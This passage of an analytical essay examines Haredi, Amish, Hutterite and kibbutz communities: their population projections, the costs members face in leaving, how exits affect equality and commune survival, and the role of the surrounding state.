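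Long-range projections have held up less well. Israeli planners used to follow the Central Bureau of Statistics' medium projection, which put Haredim at 32 per cent of the population by 2065. Regev and Miletzky now expect between 18 and 23 per cent, depending on whether fertility falls to 5 births per woman or stays at 6.2. Others still expect faster growth. The Israel Democracy Institute puts the Haredi share at almost a quarter by 2050, according to Tercatin's *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*, while Regev and Miletzky's highest growth rates imply about 18 per cent by then.

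Small differences in starting population and growth rate explain much of this disagreement. A population of 1.31 million growing at 3.45 per cent a year reaches 5.1 million after forty years, while one of 1.45 million growing at 4.2 per cent reaches 7.5 million. Neither institute is neutral, since Regev and Miletzky's institute objects to portrayals of Haredim as a threat to the country and Cahaner and Malach's promotes Haredi integration. Both nevertheless report that Haredi fertility has fallen. In Cahaner and Malach's figures, it fell from 7.5 births per woman in 2003–2005 to 6.5 in 2021–2023.

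The Hutterites show how unreliable projections from current trends can be. Until the middle of the twentieth century, Hutterite women had more than ten births each, and 98 per cent of members still stayed into the 1970s. Together, those rates would multiply the population almost fivefold every generation, but since 2009 it has grown by only 10 to 50 per cent per generation. Anabaptist World mentions later marriage, smaller families and more departures. Steven Nolt, who directs the Young Center, adds that colonies build standardised housing, so a Hutterite couple cannot extend their house as an Amish couple can.

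Something similar may be starting among the Haredim. Housing has become so expensive that young couples buy fewer apartments than they did in 2019. The share of 18- to 24-year-olds who are married has fallen from 46 per cent in 2014 to 36 per cent, and average household size has fallen since 2020. Regev and Miletzky attribute the smaller families partly to the cost of living and partly to women taking more demanding jobs.

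The evidence on whether the Amish will keep growing as fast as they have is mixed. Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018) presents an argument that Amish fertility rises and falls with the American rate, because Amish farms and businesses have to make money and most Amish accept some spacing of births. But *The persistently high fertility of a North American population* (Wasao, Anderson and Mpody, 2021) compares Amish family sizes in part of Ohio between 1988 and 2015 and finds that fertility stayed high although fewer families farmed. Amish numbers grew by only 2.5 per cent in the past year, a rate that would double their population in 28 years instead of the usual 20 or so. One year's change is weak evidence, however, because the Young Center pieces its estimates together from almanacs, newspapers and local informants.

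Selection within a group could eventually push births up again. Among Haredim, the Hasidic stream has 7 births per woman, the Litvak stream 6.6 and the Sephardic stream 5.3. If each stream kept its current birth rate, Hasidim would grow from 31 to 34 per cent of the three streams in a generation. That would raise average fertility by less than 0.1 children per woman, while changing habits have lowered it by one child per woman in about eighteen years. The models of growth hold each community's values and birth rate fixed while its share of the population changes, but in these real communities birth rates have changed faster than selection could change them.

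### What leaving costs

Poor schooling is one of the easier obstacles to leaving to measure. In Israel, 86 per cent of boys and girls in state and state-religious schools sit matriculation exams, which lead to university. Only 16 per cent of Haredi boys do, according to Cahaner and Malach, and that figure has not risen in recent years. A young man who leaves the Haredi community may have to learn basic mathematics and English before he can train for most professions.

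By contrast, 77 per cent of Haredi girls take at least one of these exams. They receive more of the schooling that is useful outside the community than their brothers do, because many Haredi women support husbands who study. Okin had expected girls in such groups to receive less schooling than boys. But schooling is only one of Galston's conditions, and a woman who marries at 22 and soon has several children may still find it harder to leave than her less educated brother.

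Haredim have also learned more about other ways of life. The share of adults who use the internet rose from 28 per cent in 2008 to 69 per cent in the latest survey. On Cahaner and Malach's figures, the population grew slightly faster after 2015 than before, so wider access to information has not yet caused a mass departure. It may have helped individuals to leave, or led some members to want changes within the community. The share of Haredi primary pupils in Haredi schools under state supervision rose from 0.6 per cent in 2014 to 7.8 per cent in 2026, though Regev and Miletzky attribute this mostly to economic pressure.

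Only 41 per cent of Haredim think they could manage an unexpected expense without help from relatives, compared with 63 per cent of other Israeli Jews. If a man's parents stop speaking to him when he leaves the community, he also loses the financial help he would need for a broken boiler or a month without work.

When a person leaves can matter as much as whether she does. The Amish baptise people as young adults, and generally shun those who leave after baptism but not those who leave before it. The Young Center's retention rate measures the share of children who decide to join, which is better evidence of consent than a count of people who never left. But these children decide after only eight years of school, and nearly everyone they know is Amish. Young Hutterites have often tried life outside the community. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Hutterites in Canada* reports that most who left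 used to return, although technology may be changing this.

These figures describe the means people have for leaving. Evidence of what leaving is like comes mainly from testimony. In *All Who Go Do Not Return* (2015), Shulem Deen tells how the Hasidic village of New Square, in New York State, expelled him for heresy, and how he later lost contact with his five children. His memoir shows that a parent who leaves can lose contact with their children, but not how often this happens.

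Organisations such as Footsteps in New York and Hillel in Israel help people who leave Haredi communities to find education, work and companionship. Surveys of former members often recruit through such organisations or online groups, which can distort the results. If 20 per cent of leavers are in serious difficulty, and half of these ask for help while only a tenth of the others do, then 56 per cent of the people an organisation meets will be in serious difficulty. Surveys can also understate the difficulty, because they miss people who returned to the community or who are too isolated to join any network. They can show which problems leavers face and what help they want, but not how common the problems are among everyone who leaves.

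### What departures do to a community

A kibbutz is a voluntary Israeli settlement whose members traditionally shared all income equally. In *The Limits of Equality*, the economist Ran Abramitzky (2007) studies what happens to such a community when its members are free to leave. He treats equal sharing as a kind of insurance. People join young, before they know who will be highly productive. Later they find out, and the productive ones could earn more elsewhere.

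Suppose that half the members of a kibbutz each produce 14 units of income a year, the other half each produce 6, and all of them could earn as much outside as they produce inside. Equal sharing gives everyone 10, so the productive members would gain 4 by leaving. If the kibbutz also owns factories and land that provide another 4 a year for each member, and anyone who leaves loses their share, everyone receives 14 and the productive members would gain nothing by leaving. If a financial crisis then reduces the income from common property to 1 per member, an equal share is worth only 11. To keep its productive members, the kibbutz must pay them 14 each, which leaves 8 for each of the others.

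In the 1980s, a government programme against inflation unexpectedly made some kibbutzim much poorer than others, and new rules stopped them from borrowing from one another. Abramitzky could therefore compare kibbutzim whose wealth had changed largely by accident. The wealthier ones lost fewer members and remained more equal. Ideology also helped to preserve equality, but less than wealth did, and it did not affect how many people left. The number of members made no difference to equality.

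More than 20 per cent of kibbutz members left between 1983 and 1995, or about 1.8 per cent a year. They were better educated and more skilled than those who stayed. *Testing Self-Selection in Migration* found that people who joined, by contrast, had earned less beforehand than those who did not. By 2004 only about 15 per cent of kibbutzim still shared everything equally. *Review of: The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, which discusses Abramitzky's later book, cautions against generalising from these years to the movement's whole history, because they were years of crisis when departures were unusually common.

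This is the strongest evidence that easy exit limits what a community can ask of its ablest members, as in the example of ten people who share equally. Kibbutzim offered their children up to fourteen years of education, and most members knew the wider society well. The evidence also complicates the case for giving leavers a share of the property, because the kind of forfeiture that trapped the Hutterites in *Hofer v. Hofer* helped sustain equality on the kibbutz. A payment large enough to let a poor member start again, but too small to tempt a productive member to leave, would preserve some freedom to leave and some equality.

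Material wealth can hold a community together, and the anthropologist Richard Sosis proposed that requiring sacrifices can too, because people who only want the benefits of membership will not fast, give up meat or wear unusual clothes for years. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this idea on 83 American communes of the nineteenth century. Religious communes lasted longer than secular ones. Religious communes that demanded more of their members also lasted longer than those that demanded less, but secular communes that demanded more did not.

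Later evidence casts doubt on how much religion itself helps communities survive. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) followed 454 modern American communes from 1995. (This Bader is a sociologist, not the philosopher who analysed Nozick's framework.) After accounting for other differences, they found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival. Communes were more likely to survive if they had more members, owned their land or had already lasted a long time.

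A simple comparison of religious and secular communes could mislead if they differ in size. Suppose that 60 per cent of large communes survive and 20 per cent of small ones do, whatever their beliefs. If four fifths of religious communes are large and four fifths of secular ones are small, 52 per cent of the religious communes will survive and only 28 per cent of the secular ones. But religion may still matter indirectly, by causing some communes to grow large and buy land. The two studies also cover different centuries, so each could be correct about the period it covers.

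If Sosis is even partly right, the separate communities that last will tend to be those that demand the most of their members, and a community that asks its members to question everything might dissolve before it learned much. The Amish, the Hutterites and the Haredim are among the communities that survived, so they provide little evidence of how long a typical experiment in living would last.

### The state behind them

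All these communities have lived under an outside power that could have destroyed them. The Ottoman sultan ruled over the millets, and modern police and courts protect the Amish and the Haredim from attack. If a colony or a Hasidic village locked up a member who wanted to leave, the police could free her. The 85 per cent of Amish children who stay, and their elders, know that nobody may lawfully imprison them for leaving. Such figures therefore don't show how the elders would behave if there were no outside power.

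Besides keeping the peace, states have given some of these communities exemptions and support. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* lists American exemptions for the Amish from the military draft, social security and school attendance up to age sixteen. The school exemption goes back to *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. In Israel, the number of men in full-time religious study rose by 83 per cent between 2013 and 2023, which Cahaner and Malach think was probably due to increased state support. A Haredi community that had to pay for its own army and scholars might have fewer children, or make different demands on its men.

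Growth can in turn give a community influence over the state that protects it. The two main Haredi parties increased their share of the Israeli vote from 8.2 per cent in 1992 to 14.1 per cent in 2022, while Haredi exemption from military service became one of the country's most bitter disputes. A majority can also use the state against a growing minority. The University of Alberta's *The Hutterian Brethren* describes how Albertans blamed Hutterites for the decline of family farms and small towns, and resented their refusal to fight. In 1942 the provincial government, acting partly out of this wartime resentment, restricted the colonies' expansion. Slow-growing communities might want to impose similar limits on fast-growing ones.

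The Hutterites' experience during the First World War bears on life without a common guardian. Those in the United States met hostility as German speakers, and military prisons abused their conscientious objectors. Many of the colonies moved to Canada. No authority above the two countries could make the United States release them or make Canada admit them, so their exit depended on the willingness of both governments.
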